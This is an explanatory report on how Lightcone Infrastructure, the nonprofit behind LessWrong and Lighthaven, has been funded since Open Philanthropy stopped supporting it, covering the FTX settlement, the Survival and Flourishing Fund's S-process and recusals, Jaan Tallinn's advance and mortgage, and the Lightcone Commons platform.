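# How Lightcone Infrastructure has been funded since Open Philanthropy stopped supporting it

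## Lightcone Infrastructure and the funders it lost

Lightcone Infrastructure is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, led by Oliver Habryka. It runs websites, a conference campus and grantmaking software for people who work on the risks of advanced AI, and for the rationality community, a loose movement of people who try to reason more accurately and who took up AI risk early. Its oldest project is LessWrong, a discussion forum that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Activity there had dwindled by 2015, according to the EA Forum's wiki, and a full-time team relaunched the site in late 2017. The team took the name Lightcone Infrastructure in 2021, when its work had spread beyond the forum. At first it was not a separate legal entity and operated under the Center for Applied Rationality, another Berkeley charity. Habryka later moved it into a new charity, as he explained on Lightcone's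 page on the funding site Manifund.

The team also runs the AI Alignment Forum, a sister site for research on making AI systems do what people intend. Its most expensive project is Lighthaven, a campus of about 30,000 square feet in downtown Berkeley that hosts conferences and research fellowships. Lightcone bought the property, then a hotel, for $16.5 million and spent about $6 million renovating it. Lightcone has also built software for giving money away. Several grantmakers use its S-process to turn evaluators' opinions into grants, and in 2026 it built *Lightcone Commons*, a platform where funders can share the cost of projects they agree on. In 2025 it designed the website for *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress by the AI Futures Project. Lightcone's funders did not all want to pay for the same parts of this work.

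### Three funders

In Lightcone's late-2024 fundraising post, Habryka attributed the large items of its income to Open Philanthropy, the FTX Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). SFF organises grant recommendations for donors, mainly the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn.

According to the wiki entry, LessWrong and Lightcone had received over $2.3 million through SFF, $2 million from the Future Fund and $760,000 from Open Philanthropy by July 2022. Open Philanthropy remained the smallest of the three until September 2022, when it recommended two grants totalling $4.5 million over two years, almost six times everything it had given before. The money was for general support, so Lightcone could spend it on the forum, the shared offices it then ran in Berkeley, or something else.

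The Future Fund gave away money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and collapsed when FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. The $2 million figure probably understates what Lightcone received. Habryka later wrote that Lightcone had returned around half of its Future Fund money, and Tallinn and an associated company put up $1.7 million for that settlement, which suggests an original sum well above $3 million. None of it went directly to Lighthaven. But by Habryka's account, the Future Fund had encouraged Lightcone to expand aggressively, and he never planned for the campus to break even. The collapse left Lightcone with a building it had chosen on the assumption that philanthropic money would stay plentiful.

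Open Philanthropy investigated charities and recommended grants, but in most cases Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, paid for them. For years the distinction hardly mattered. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, a discussion thread started by Open Philanthropy's Luke Muehlhauser, Habryka recalled that Good Ventures had almost never turned down a recommendation. Muehlhauser disputed several of Habryka's other claims but agreed that people should stop saying "Open Philanthropy is funding" a project, since the two organisations' decisions had diverged.

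### How Open Philanthropy's support ended

Open Philanthropy first showed signs of withdrawing in 2023, while Good Ventures was still funding Lightcone. It recommended a further $2.96 million over two years, of which $2.59 million was for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects. The other $370,000 was an "exit grant", a last payment to soften the end of support for the rest of Lightcone's work. The larger part comes to about $1.3 million a year, close to the $1.2 million that Habryka gave at around that time as LessWrong's yearly cost, so Open Philanthropy was in effect now supporting only the website.

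Open Philanthropy's grant page doesn't explain why it narrowed its support. Habryka has said that, after six months of delays, Open Philanthropy unexpectedly told him it would fund only LessWrong, and that it never asked what the other projects would cost. He most minded losing funding for the grantmaking software, but he conceded that this decision wasn't crazy, since the software served Tallinn's giving and Tallinn was arguably the better person to pay for it.

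The second step came on 14 June 2024, when Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, posted *An update from Good Ventures* to the EA Forum, the main discussion site of the effective altruism movement. In it, Good Ventures announced that it was leaving "a handful of sub-causes", which made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. It said that it had expanded too fast and that each new sub-cause took time and energy its leaders had not allowed for. It also said that the decision did not reflect on the value of the grantees' work, and that Good Ventures, not Open Philanthropy's staff, had made it.

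The statement doesn't list the sub-causes or mention Lightcone or rationality, but people involved linked it to Lightcone. In the discussion under Berger's post, Habryka complained that Open Philanthropy could no longer make grants to Lightcone. That autumn he told prospective donors in a fundraising post that Good Ventures would refuse any future recommendation to fund it. Eli Rose, a grantmaker who had worked on several of Open Philanthropy's grants to Lightcone, confirmed in a comment on that post that Good Ventures had left "this broad space".

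Open Philanthropy's grant pages don't give payment dates, so it is harder to tell when Lightcone received its last payment. A two-year award made in 2023 would nominally run into 2025, but in late 2024 Habryka wrote that Lightcone was no longer getting any money from Open Philanthropy or Good Ventures and had about $200,000 in the bank. Both can be true, because foundations often pay multi-year grants early or in a few instalments. The income had probably stopped by the end of 2024, whatever period the grant was meant to cover.

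### The reasons each side gives

Habryka's explanation, in the 2024 post, was that Open Philanthropy seemed to be avoiding anything that might do too much damage to Moskovitz's public reputation. In practice, this meant it could not recommend Good Ventures money for a project that did almost any amount of "rationality community building", even if such work was a small part of what the organisation did, and even if there was a strong case for a grant on other grounds. Habryka found the exact boundaries confusing and thought they were still being worked out, but Lightcone seemed to him "solidly out".

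He expanded on this in *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025), a podcast interview co-hosted by Timothy Telleen-Lawton, where he dated Moskovitz's change of attitude to between mid-2023 and early 2024 and described how it affected individual grants. He said Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. By his account, a project's reputational risk therefore had to look low at a glance to someone who would not hear the case for the project. He does not work for Open Philanthropy, and the hosts called the episode pretty one-sided. Open Philanthropy declined to record its own episode and sent a written response.

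Moskovitz complained on the EA Forum that everyone else had framed the debate as one about reputation, when his concern was where his responsibility lay. "I do want agency over our grants," he wrote. He did not want to see someone he loathed given a platform and then "discover I paid for the platform". He blamed rationalists in particular for making room for such people through their habit of "decoupling", which means judging a person's ideas on one subject separately from their views on others. He also saw his energy as limited and was reluctant to spend it on causes he had no strong conviction about. In the exchange with Habryka, he said that he had first tried to cut selectively, but that this didn't work because he couldn't predict from a first impression which grants he would come to regret. He no longer wanted to be responsible for the rationality community, even if funding it did more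 good than harm in expectation.

Listeners argued in the comments on *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* about how far apart these accounts are. One of them thought that "concerned about his reputation" left out something important and made Moskovitz look worse than he deserved, but accepted that reputation had been part of the calculation. Habryka replied that Moskovitz had confirmed the broad strokes and was only uncomfortable with what they implied.

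A quieter Lightcone might have kept its funding if the only problem was bad press, but any open forum would be a problem for a funder who feels responsible for whoever speaks on a platform he has paid for. Habryka told Moskovitz that a discussion platform that works properly will nearly always host people its creators, himself included, despise. Evidence of LessWrong's usefulness would not have settled their disagreement on that point.

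Open Philanthropy had collected some such evidence itself. In 2020 it surveyed about 200 people whose work on global catastrophic risks it thought promising, asking what had helped them enter the field or made them more productive. It weighted the answers by how much it valued each respondent's work, and estimated that LessWrong cost $46 per point of impact, against $88 for the careers charity 80,000 Hours and $223 for the Centre for Effective Altruism together with the EA Forum. In the table that Habryka published, only SPARC, a largely volunteer-run programme, had a lower cost per point. In a second survey, of about 350 people in 2023, LessWrong was again among the influences that respondents named most often. Rose considered this good evidence of a large effect on careers in AI safety, but cautioned that the people who answer such a survey are mostly those who benefited, so it captures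 few of the harms.

Habryka concludes that none of Lightcone's past funders had come to think less of its cost-effectiveness, and that they stopped for reasons that had little to do with it. Rose's comment supports only part of that. Rose thought LessWrong and the Alignment Forum were strongly positive, and that donors who shared Lightcone's goals could reasonably count it among their best options. But Open Philanthropy had never decided for itself whether to renew its funding, or for how much, because Good Ventures' exit made the question moot. "I'm not sure where we would have landed," Rose wrote. Rose thought an extra dollar probably did less for LessWrong than for many other grantees, since users write most of what appears there, and had no strong view on Lightcone's other projects.

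Given this and the 2023 exit grant, Habryka's account fits LessWrong much better than it fits Lighthaven or the grantmaking software. Good Ventures stopped funding a forum that Open Philanthropy's staff rated highly and might well have kept funding, while support for the other two was already ending.

### Whether the bar still holds

In October 2025 Berger announced that Good Ventures would again consider funding some of the areas it had closed, most of them case by case. These were the moral status of digital minds, a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy, and a few smaller areas such as research on the long-run future. He did not name rationality community building.

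Open Philanthropy has also become less dependent on Good Ventures. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, and in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* it reported directing over $200 million that year from other donors, more than double the previous figure. A bar set by Good Ventures need not bind those donors, so Coefficient Giving could in principle recommend Lightcone to one of them. But in Lightcone's December 2025 fundraising post, Habryka wrote that Coefficient Giving "appears to continue to have some kind of blacklist" on recommending grants to Lightcone, and that as far as he knew Lightcone would depend mainly on non-institutional donors through at least 2026. The evidence that the bar held in 2026 is therefore a forecast made just before the year began by Habryka, whose own organization was excluded. The forecast is credible because Good Ventures had revised its list two months earlier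 and left Lightcone's category off, but Habryka was inferring the policy from outside Coefficient Giving.

### From $8 million a year to $3 million

Habryka says that over 2023, as Lightcone lost funding and individual donors helped fill the gap, it shrank from an $8 million-a-year organisation to a $3 million one. The larger figure comes from a period when Lightcone was rebuilding a hotel.

In a breakdown published while he was making the cuts, he put the previous year's spending at $10.5 million. This consisted of $6.25 million for the renovation, $2.25 million for the Berkeley offices and related housing, $1.2 million for LessWrong, and $800,000 for overheads and small projects. The renovation raised the property's value by about $3.2 million, leaving a net cost of $7.3 million, close to the figure he later quoted. He warned that the table was still misleading because it assigned the cost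 of long-lasting building work to a single year.

He forecast $4 million in costs for the year ahead, including $1.6 million for nine staff and $1 million in mortgage interest. Subtracting $1 million in expected rental income left $3 million. Of the $4.3 million drop between the two net figures, about $2.4 million came from the renovation winding down and $1 million from rental income. Other running costs fell by only about $1 million because the new mortgage interest offset part of the savings from no longer paying for the offices.

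The organisation did not shrink by anything close to five-eighths, but it ran short of money. By the end of 2024, its staff had been working for six to eight months at half their normal salaries on average. Habryka had given up his own pay and donated about $300,000 to Lightcone at the end of 2023 to keep it running. He did not think Lightcone could keep paying so little for long without losing staff.

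## How the Survival and Flourishing Fund decides what Lightcone gets

By the end of 2024, SFF was the only one of Lightcone's three large funders still supporting it. In each round, Tallinn decides SFF's grants with a panel of "recommenders", whose opinions go into the S-process. The name is short for "simulation process", because Tallinn and the panel can simulate how the grants would change if he trusted some recommenders more than others.

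### From application to grant

An applicant to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) fills in one form, which also requests a speculation grant, a quick early payment. Tallinn or an SFF adviser chooses "speculators", who can approve these requests at any time of year. SFF says most organisations get the money within a month of approval. Approval also guarantees the application a place in a full round. A recommender can add an application that no speculator backed, but over 95% of the applications that past panels evaluated had a speculation grant.

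SFF subtracts the speculation grant from the amount the panel later recommends. If the panel recommends less than the speculation grant, the applicant still keeps the full grant. Lightcone's speculation grant in 2025 was $150,000, which gave it part of its money earlier but did not increase the total. In 2024 it was $420,000 out of a recommended $513,500, according to SFF's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), so speculators had awarded most of that year's money before the panel finished.

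SFF draws up a list of possible recommenders with its funders and invites people from it. Twelve served in 2025, three of them anonymously. The core of the method has changed little since 2021, according to *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and has taken part in four rounds. In 2021 Tallinn chose the panel partly at random, seeking a range of views and a mix of new recommenders and experienced ones. At their first meeting the recommenders voted on each other's conflicts of interest. Anyone with a conflict involving an applicant could answer questions about it, but had to stay out of the rest of the discussion and could not recommend money for it.

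Recommenders don't name a grant size. For each applicant they want to fund, they draw a marginal utility function, a curve that shows how much good the next dollar would do given what the applicant has already received in the round. In 2021 the curve had three settings: the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money is useless, and how the line bends between the two. By default the line is straight. If the first dollar is worth *a* and money becomes useless at *b*, then the next dollar after *x* dollars is worth

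*a* × (1 − *x*/*b*)

If an applicant could use up to $1 million, the dollar at the $500,000 mark would therefore do half as much good as the first. This helps applicants with credible plans for a lot of money, because their curves fall more slowly. It also makes the upper limit easy to get wrong. *SFF is very suboptimal*, a post by a recommender in the 2026 round, describes an experienced colleague whose curves implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million. The colleague raised some of the limits after the author objected. A panel member who suspected he was this colleague endorsed the post but replied that the numbers had made more sense in context.

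The recommenders then discuss their evaluations and revise their curves. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, they choose discussion topics by approval voting, in which each person can vote for as many topics as they like, and their inputs become final at the end of the last meeting. Tallinn meanwhile draws a curve for each recommender, showing how much he values letting that person direct another dollar. These curves determine how much money each recommender controls. In 2021 the recommender with the most money directed about twice as much as the one with the least.

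Once the curves are settled, the software simulates the recommenders taking turns to give out money. In 2021, each turn was worth $1,000. The money goes to the applicant with the highest value on that recommender's curves, given what everyone has allocated so far. The software never compares one recommender's scores with another's, so someone who marks out of 100 has no more influence than someone who marks out of 10. An applicant does well if it is at or near the top of one recommender's list, even if the rest of the panel thinks it useless. SFF says the method favours things that "at least one Recommender is excited to fund".

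Tallinn can adjust the resulting amounts before he finalizes his grants. He can also fund things the process did not endorse, or drop a recommendation that proves too much trouble to carry out.

SFF made two changes in 2024 and kept them in 2025. The first was to split the panel into a Main Track of six recommenders and Freedom and Fairness Tracks of three each. The Freedom Track is concerned with AI and concentrations of authority, and the Fairness Track with using AI to empower the disempowered. Recommenders on any track can fund any eligible applicant, and in 2025 they funded across tracks so often that SFF called the distinctions less meaningful. The second change was to add the Synthetic Mean Recommender, a simulated panel member whose curves are the average of everyone else's. As a result, some money goes to applicants that many recommenders like moderately but none puts first. An applicant's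 total is the sum of what the three tracks and the synthetic mean recommend.

SFF's mathematics is more precise than the recommenders' judgments it relies on. In 2026, SFF told recommenders to expect about 30 hours of work, and there were roughly 200 applications, up from about 120 the year before. *SFF is very suboptimal* suggests that recommenders read none of them in full. A member of SFF's team replied that recommenders only had to skim most applications and form opinions on 50, and that they divided up the work. Mowshowitz thought the criticisms were valid and the process was under a lot of strain, but still considered it good overall. Such hurried work probably favours organisations that recommenders already know, including Lightcone, but the people who know Lightcone best are also the most likely to have a conflict of interest.

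### An invented example

In this invented example, Tallinn lets three recommenders, Ana, Ben and Cal, direct $100,000 each, and the only applicants are a forum and a laboratory. All the curves are straight lines that reach zero at $300,000, so they differ only in the value of the first dollar. Ana scores the first dollar at 10 for the forum and 2 for the laboratory, and Ben scores it at 6 and 4. Cal thinks the forum is useless and gives it 0, but gives the laboratory 10.

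At first Ana and Ben fund the forum while Cal funds the laboratory. When each has spent $75,000, the forum has $150,000 and the laboratory has $75,000. The forum is halfway to its limit, so its next dollar is worth 3 to Ben, half of his original 6. The laboratory is a quarter of the way to its limit, so its next dollar is also worth 3 to him, three-quarters of his original 4. From then on Ben splits his money to keep these two values equal. Ana is still giving everything to the forum, so he puts $20,000 of his last $25,000 into the laboratory. The forum ends up with $180,000 and the laboratory with $120,000.

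Now suppose Ana is a friend of the forum's founder and has to recuse herself. She still has $100,000 to direct, but it all goes to the laboratory. Because the laboratory is now getting more and the forum less, Ben gives the forum all of his money instead of $80,000. His extra $20,000 replaces only a fifth of what Ana would have given, so the forum's grant falls to $100,000.

| Recommender | First dollar: forum | First dollar: laboratory | Gives forum, no recusals | Gives forum, Ana recused | Gives forum, Ben recused |
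|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 2 | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 |
| Ben | 6 | 4 | $80,000 | $100,000 | $0 |
| Cal | 0 | 10 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| **Forum's total** | | | **$180,000** | **$100,000** | **$100,000** |

The last column shows that in this example, losing the less enthusiastic backer reduces the forum's grant just as much. Ana still puts the forum first, but she was already giving it all the money she could direct. One keen backer can get an applicant funded, but the size of the grant also depends on how much money that backer controls and who else backs the applicant. The funder could make up the difference by letting Ana direct more money or by raising the forum's grant himself at the end.

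### What recusals do to Lightcone's grants

Habryka wrote in late 2024 that about half of SFF's recommenders have usually had to recuse themselves from decisions about Lightcone. He said this was because SFF is strict about recusals and his team is friends with many of the people SFF recruits. Mowshowitz had to recuse himself in 2021. He wasn't sure this was necessary, and he believed it cost Lightcone a decent amount of money.

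Recusals could reduce Lightcone's grants by more or less than half. The loss would be smaller if the remaining recommenders gave more to compensate, as Ben did, or if Tallinn topped up the result. It could be larger because friends of the team are probably more likely than strangers to rate its work highly.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) breaks down Lightcone's recommended $1,311,000 by track. Set beside the previous year's figures and the total that each track recommended in 2025, it shows how narrow the support was:

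| Source of recommendation | Lightcone, 2024 | Lightcone, 2025 | Lightcone's share of the source's 2025 total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | $439,000 | $1,245,000 | 8.3% |
| Freedom Track | $28,000 | $26,000 | 0.2% |
| Fairness Track | $0 | $0 | 0% |
| Synthetic mean | $47,000 | $40,000 | 1.1% |

The Main Track supplied 95% of Lightcone's money in 2025. Only two applicants got more from it, so any recusals did not prevent a large grant. The Freedom Track had almost as much to give, about $14 million against the Main Track's $15 million, but gave Lightcone almost nothing. SFF does not publish recusals or individual recommenders' amounts with its results, so outsiders can't tell whether the small figures reflect conflicts of interest or a preference for other applicants. The synthetic mean is also hard to interpret, because the announcement doesn't explain how the average treats recused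 recommenders.

The growth between the two years came entirely from the Main Track. Its recommendations to all applicants rose by about a quarter, while its recommendation to Lightcone nearly tripled. Part of Lightcone's increase may come from a boost that the 2025 software gave to applicants who took some of their money as a matching pledge, as Lightcone did. The panel also changed. SFF named three of the six Main Track recommenders in 2024 and four in 2025, and nobody appears on both lists. A future panel could easily be less keen on Lightcone, and SFF warns applicants that past funding doesn't guarantee another recommendation.

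Lightcone can't plan around these grants with much confidence. *SFF is very suboptimal* counts five months between the application deadline and the decision, and argues that almost no applicant can predict its grant, partly because Tallinn sets the total budget and each recommender's share only at the end.

### Builder and beneficiary

Lightcone helped build the software used to recommend its grants, working with Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC, the company that runs SFF), the AI researcher Andrew Critch and others. Funders have used the software to give away more than $100 million. Habryka was also a recommender in a 2021 round that awarded money to Lightcone, although the conflict rules would have kept him from recommending any of it.

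Those rules are the main safeguard, and Habryka's complaint that they cost Lightcone money is some evidence that SFF enforces them. Tallinn's control over the final amounts is another safeguard, since he would have to approve a strange result before paying for it. SFF also publishes the grants and marks those that a recommender wished to disown publicly. Lightcone's grants had no such mark in 2024 or 2025. A member of SFF's team said in reply to *SFF is very suboptimal* that the software logs every edit, so there should be a record if anyone changed a recommender's inputs.

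None of this fully covers the design of the method. A recusal keeps someone from judging one applicant, but whoever designs the curves, the turn-taking or the synthetic mean affects every applicant, including their own organisation. Friends can also influence a panel without voting, even if they only answer its questions. When recommenders stay anonymous, outsiders can't check for ties that the panel missed or chose to overlook.

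There is no public evidence that Lightcone tilted the software in its own favour, and a method that leads half the panel to recuse themselves seems unlikely to have been designed for that purpose. SFC now handles bug reports and plans improvements, so Lightcone has less room to influence the process than when it was building the software. Habryka has acknowledged the conflict of interest in a related case. He did not feel comfortable applying to Lightspeed Grants, Lightcone's own grant round, because software that funds its makers raises worries about corruption.

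### Lightcone Commons

*Lightcone Commons*, the platform Lightcone launched in 2026, adapts the S-process. Funders can choose projects themselves or defer to "evaluators", who do much the same job as SFF's recommenders. Everyone submits a funding order, a ranking of where money should go first and when to move on to the next choice. Habryka dropped SFF's tracks, its compulsory meetings and its requirement that applicants have a speculation grant, and he lets evaluators ignore fields they know little about. He planned a round every three months.

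When several funders want the same project, they split the cost in proportion to the total each is giving away. Suppose a funder with $10 million would support a project up to $100,000, and another with $5 million would support it up to $150,000. They share the first $100,000 two to one, and the second funder pays the remaining $50,000 alone. The first pays about $67,000 in all and the second about $83,000. The rule is meant to make funders less tempted to wait for somebody else to pay.

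The launch post for *Lightcone Commons* tentatively lists the funders for the first round. Tallinn planned to give $10 million if the others together matched it. Moskovitz planned to give about $5 million, and $10 million over the first year if the round went well. Two anonymous donors planned to give at least $5 million between them. The Long Term Future Fund and the ARM Fund, which both make grants to reduce risks from AI, planned to give about $2 million each, and two individuals planned to give smaller sums. The others planned to give more than $14 million in total, enough to meet Tallinn's condition, but any of them could still withdraw.

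Before the first round, Habryka forecast that it would pay out between $15 million and $25 million. According to the platform's own site, Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy*, the round's grants are now settled. Funders have two months to send the money after they commit, so if they committed around 23 October as planned, some grants may not arrive until late December.

The launch post does not address whether Lightcone can receive grants through the platform. The published rules don't forbid it. Evaluators can recommend any organisation, funders can't block each other's grants, and the post contains no equivalent of SFF's recusals. Habryka is one of the evaluators. His earlier refusal to apply to Lightspeed Grants suggests he might hold back again, but that was a personal choice and doesn't bind the platform. Funders' main protection is openness. By default they can see every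 evaluator's funding order, and they can withdraw before the round closes if they dislike where their money would go.

Lightcone charges for running the platform. Funders pay 5% on top of their grants, of which 3% goes to Lightcone Commons and 2% to the evaluators whose advice they follow. On $15–25 million of grants, the platform's share would be $450,000 to $750,000 a round, before discounts for large donors and the cost of screening applications and sending out the money. Moskovitz's planned $5 million would bring in about $150,000 in fees at the full rate, even though Good Ventures no longer gives Lightcone grants.

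## What Jaan Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund have paid

Tallinn gives Lightcone money through SFF. He also owns the company that lent Lightcone $20 million for Lighthaven, and he helped Lightcone settle a lawsuit by the FTX estate. He is recovering part of the settlement money from Lightcone's later grants, so Lightcone receives less than SFF announces.

### Recommendations by round

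These are SFF's recommendations for Lightcone's own work:

| Round | Recommended | Speculation grant (included) | Share of the round's total | Receiving charity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six rounds, late 2019 to mid-2022 | over $2.3 million | – | about 7% | – |
| Second half of 2023 | $410,000 | $250,000 | 4.5% | Center for Applied Rationality |
| 2024 | $513,500 | $420,000 | 2.7% | Lightcone |
| 2025 | $1,311,000 | $150,000 | 3.8% | Lightcone |

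The first row compares the EA Forum wiki's figure for LessWrong and Lightcone with the round totals in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. The table omits the late 2022 and early 2023 rounds, so it doesn't add up to everything SFF has recommended.

Lightcone's share of SFF's money fell by more than half between the early rounds and 2024, then partly recovered. The amount Tallinn gives away grew a lot over the same period. If Lightcone's share had stayed at its 2024 level of 2.7% in 2025, it would have received about $930,000, so the larger total explains roughly half of that year's increase.

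Tallinn gave all $410,000 that Lightcone received in the 2023 round. The round's second funder was the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) lists no money for Lightcone from the institute or from Lightcone's own Lightspeed Grants.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* gave September 2026 as the expected date for the main results. The figures here stop at 2025 and exclude any later SFF recommendations.

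### Grants that only pass through Lightcone

Lightcone also acts as a fiscal sponsor, which means it receives grants for projects that have no charity of their own. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund named it as the receiving charity for four of these:

- $371,000 for AI Lab Watch, Zach Stein-Perlman's project on the safety practices of AI companies
- $338,000 for a project called Missing Measures
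- $258,000 for research led by John Wentworth
- $230,000 for research led by David Lorell

Together they come to $1,197,000, almost as much as Lightcone's own recommendation. Adding up all the 2025 grants with Lightcone as the receiving charity therefore gives $2,508,000, nearly double the amount recommended for Lightcone itself. The same method would miss the 2023 grant, because SFF sent it to the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which Lightcone was then part of.

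The main 2024 round included one such grant, for the Macrostrategy Research Initiative. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $154,000, but it had already awarded a speculation grant of $170,000, so the grant remained $170,000.

Habryka says fiscal sponsors usually keep 6% to 12% of what they take in and that Lightcone mostly charges nothing. At those rates, Lightcone would have earned $72,000 to $144,000 on the 2025 grants.

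### The FTX estate's claim

After FTX went bankrupt, its administrators tried to repay its creditors by recovering money it had given away. In 2024 they took CFAR and Lightcone to court. The Guardian reported that they wanted almost $5 million.

Protos' *FTX chasing $5M spent on ‘right-wing’ conference venue* lists some of FTX's payments. FTX made 14 wire transfers to CFAR, worth $2.9 million, on top of earlier payments. It also sent a $1 million deposit for the Rose Garden Inn, the hotel that became Lighthaven, which FTX's administrators called an unrepaid loan. In October 2022, a month before it collapsed, FTX approved a further $1.5 million grant to Lightcone. The administrators complained that CFAR had ignored them for months in 2023 and replied only after they asked the court to make it hand over information.

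Habryka denied that any FTX money went into buying Lighthaven. The loan from Tallinn's company supports his denial, since it covered the whole $16.5 million price and left $3.5 million for renovation. But the loan doesn't show what happened to the $1 million deposit. FTX's grants for other work may also have left Lightcone with more of its own money to spend on the building.

By late 2024 Lightcone had settled. Habryka wrote that it returned half of its Future Fund money and spent another 15% on legal fees. If the original sum was close to the $5 million in dispute, Lightcone paid back about $2.5 million and spent about $750,000 on lawyers. These are estimates, because the estate may have claimed more than Lightcone thought it had received.

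### The settlement advance

Tallinn and Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC) put $1.7 million towards the settlement, mostly as an advance on future donations. Tallinn would pay only half of what SFF or similar processes recommended for Lightcone until the halves he kept added up to $1.29 million. The remaining $410,000 was in effect a gift. Habryka attributes the difference to complications in the settlement talks, and says Tallinn came to think $1.29 million was fairer.

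Tallinn will recover $1.29 million this way only if SFF recommends $2.58 million. Habryka describes no obligation for Lightcone to repay the balance if the recommendations stop. Without one, the advance is much safer for Lightcone than an ordinary loan.

Lightcone also appears to have received $1,720,000 in 2024 from SFF's Initiative Committee, which makes grants without waiting for applications. This is probably the same money. The amounts match after rounding, and the grant apparently went through CFAR, a defendant in the lawsuit, whereas SFF sent Lightcone's ordinary grant that year to Lightcone's own charity. But Habryka names SFC as a contributor, and its share may not have gone through SFF. The table of recommendations leaves this grant out to avoid counting $1.7 million twice.

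### The matching pledge

SFF began offering matching pledges in 2025. Applicants could take some or all of their money as a promise to match outside donations, and they chose the rate and deadline. The available rates ranged from 0.25x, where Tallinn adds 25 cents to each dollar donated, to 4x. Of the 29 organisations with pledges, 22 chose 1x, while Lightcone and three others chose 0.25x. Lightcone's deadline was 31 March 2026.

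The Survival and Flourishing Fund wanted its grantees to find more donors and depend on it less. Applicants had a more immediate reason to accept a matching pledge, which was that it boosted their evaluations. The boost reflected how much outside money the pledge would require, so a low matching rate, which requires more outside money for each of Tallinn's dollars, presumably earned a bigger boost. A low rate also makes the pledge harder to claim in full, but Lightcone needed about $2 million from donors for 2026 anyway and was hoping for $3 million.

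Lightcone told donors that SFF would match up to $2.6 million of their gifts. At the 25% rate, the match would be

$2,600,000 × 0.25 = $650,000

Tallinn keeps half of this towards the advance, which leaves Lightcone with

$650,000 × 0.5 = $325,000

or 12.5% of what donors gave.

SFF lists a pledge of only $500,000, which $2 million of donations would use up. The missing $150,000 equals Lightcone's speculation grant. SFF's totals for 2025 include $880,000 of speculation grants awarded as matching pledges, and Lightcone's was almost certainly among them. If so, Lightcone had to raise money before it could collect the $150,000, and didn't get the early cash that a speculation grant normally provides. The other $661,000 of Lightcone's 2025 recommendation had no matching condition.

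A donor who gave $1,000 therefore brought Lightcone $125 in cash and reduced the balance of the advance by another $125. The reduction is worth something only if SFF keeps recommending grants.

The pledge probably didn't lead people to give much more. A 12.5% match is a small incentive, and several donors who explained their gifts under the fundraising post wrote about what LessWrong and Lighthaven had done for them and didn't mention the match. The pledge did make Tallinn's money conditional, so each gift brought Lightcone something extra as long as the total stayed below $2.6 million. But Tallinn would probably have given any unclaimed money to other charities, so the match did more to direct money to Lightcone than to increase giving overall.

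### How much Tallinn has recovered

Neither Tallinn nor Lightcone seems to have published a running balance, but the recommendations allow an estimate:

| Recommendation | Amount | Withheld half (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $513,500 | $0 to $256,750 |
| 2025, no matching condition | $661,000 | $330,500 |
| 2025, matching pledge | up to $650,000 | up to $325,000 |
| **Total** | | **$330,500 to $912,250** |

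The 2024 figure is uncertain because SFF had already awarded $420,000 of that year's money as a speculation grant, perhaps before Tallinn agreed to the advance. The pledge figure depends on how much donors gave. It is unlikely to be zero, because Habryka expected to close Lightcone if it couldn't raise about $1.4 million, and Lightcone is still running. Donations of $1.4 million would have let Tallinn keep $175,000. A realistic total is therefore between about $500,000 and $900,000, or 40% to 70% of the $1.29 million.

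In December 2025, Habryka wrote that if Lightcone met its fundraising target, it would be very close to receiving SFF's recommendations in full again, but by the estimate above, at least $378,000 would still have been outstanding. He may have been counting other money from Tallinn, such as some SFF funds that he said arrived in mid-2025.

The amount of the advance still outstanding affects how much Tallinn would pay Lightcone in the 2026 round, in which the Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million. Suppose the fund again recommended $1,311,000 for Lightcone, all without conditions. If $378,000 were outstanding, Tallinn would withhold that amount and pay $933,000. If about $785,000 were outstanding, he would pay $655,500 and still have some of the advance to recover from a later round.

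### Was a sixth of the 2022 funding left?

Habryka told donors in late 2024 that Lightcone had, "extremely roughly", one sixth of its 2022 funding left. He reasoned that two of its three funders had stopped giving and the third was holding back half. That calculation is valid only if the three had been giving equal amounts, which they had not.

The grants in Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support* averaged $2.25 million a year. The Future Fund probably gave at least $3.4 million, which is twice the settlement advance. SFF's first six rounds averaged a little over $800,000 a year. These add up to a 2022 baseline of about $6.5 million.

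Half of SFF's 2024 recommendation is $257,000, or 4% of the baseline. Half of the 2025 recommendation, assuming donors unlocked the whole pledge, is $655,500, or 10%. If the baseline leaves out the FTX money that Lightcone had to return, the shares rise to 5% and 14%. Habryka's figure of one sixth was therefore too high, even for 2025.

The drop was also more gradual than a comparison with 2022 suggests. The awards in Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* (2023) averaged another $1.48 million a year, so the full loss came only when that money ran out.

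### The Lighthaven mortgage

*Who is Slimrock Investments Pte. Ltd*, a question posted online after the sale, pointed out that county records linked Slimrock, a little-known Singapore company, to Lightcone's purchase of the hotel. Tallinn owns the company. According to the FTX estate's court filings, Slimrock lent Lightcone $20 million under a deed of trust and an assignment of rents. The deed lets Slimrock force a sale if Lightcone defaults, and the assignment gives it a claim on the property's rental income. Lightcone completed the purchase on about 4 November 2022, a week before FTX filed for bankruptcy.

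Habryka once said that one of Tallinn's companies owned all the equity in Lighthaven, but the court filings describe a Lightcone entity as the buyer and Slimrock as the lender. He probably meant that the debt was as large as the building's value, which left nothing for the FTX estate to seize.

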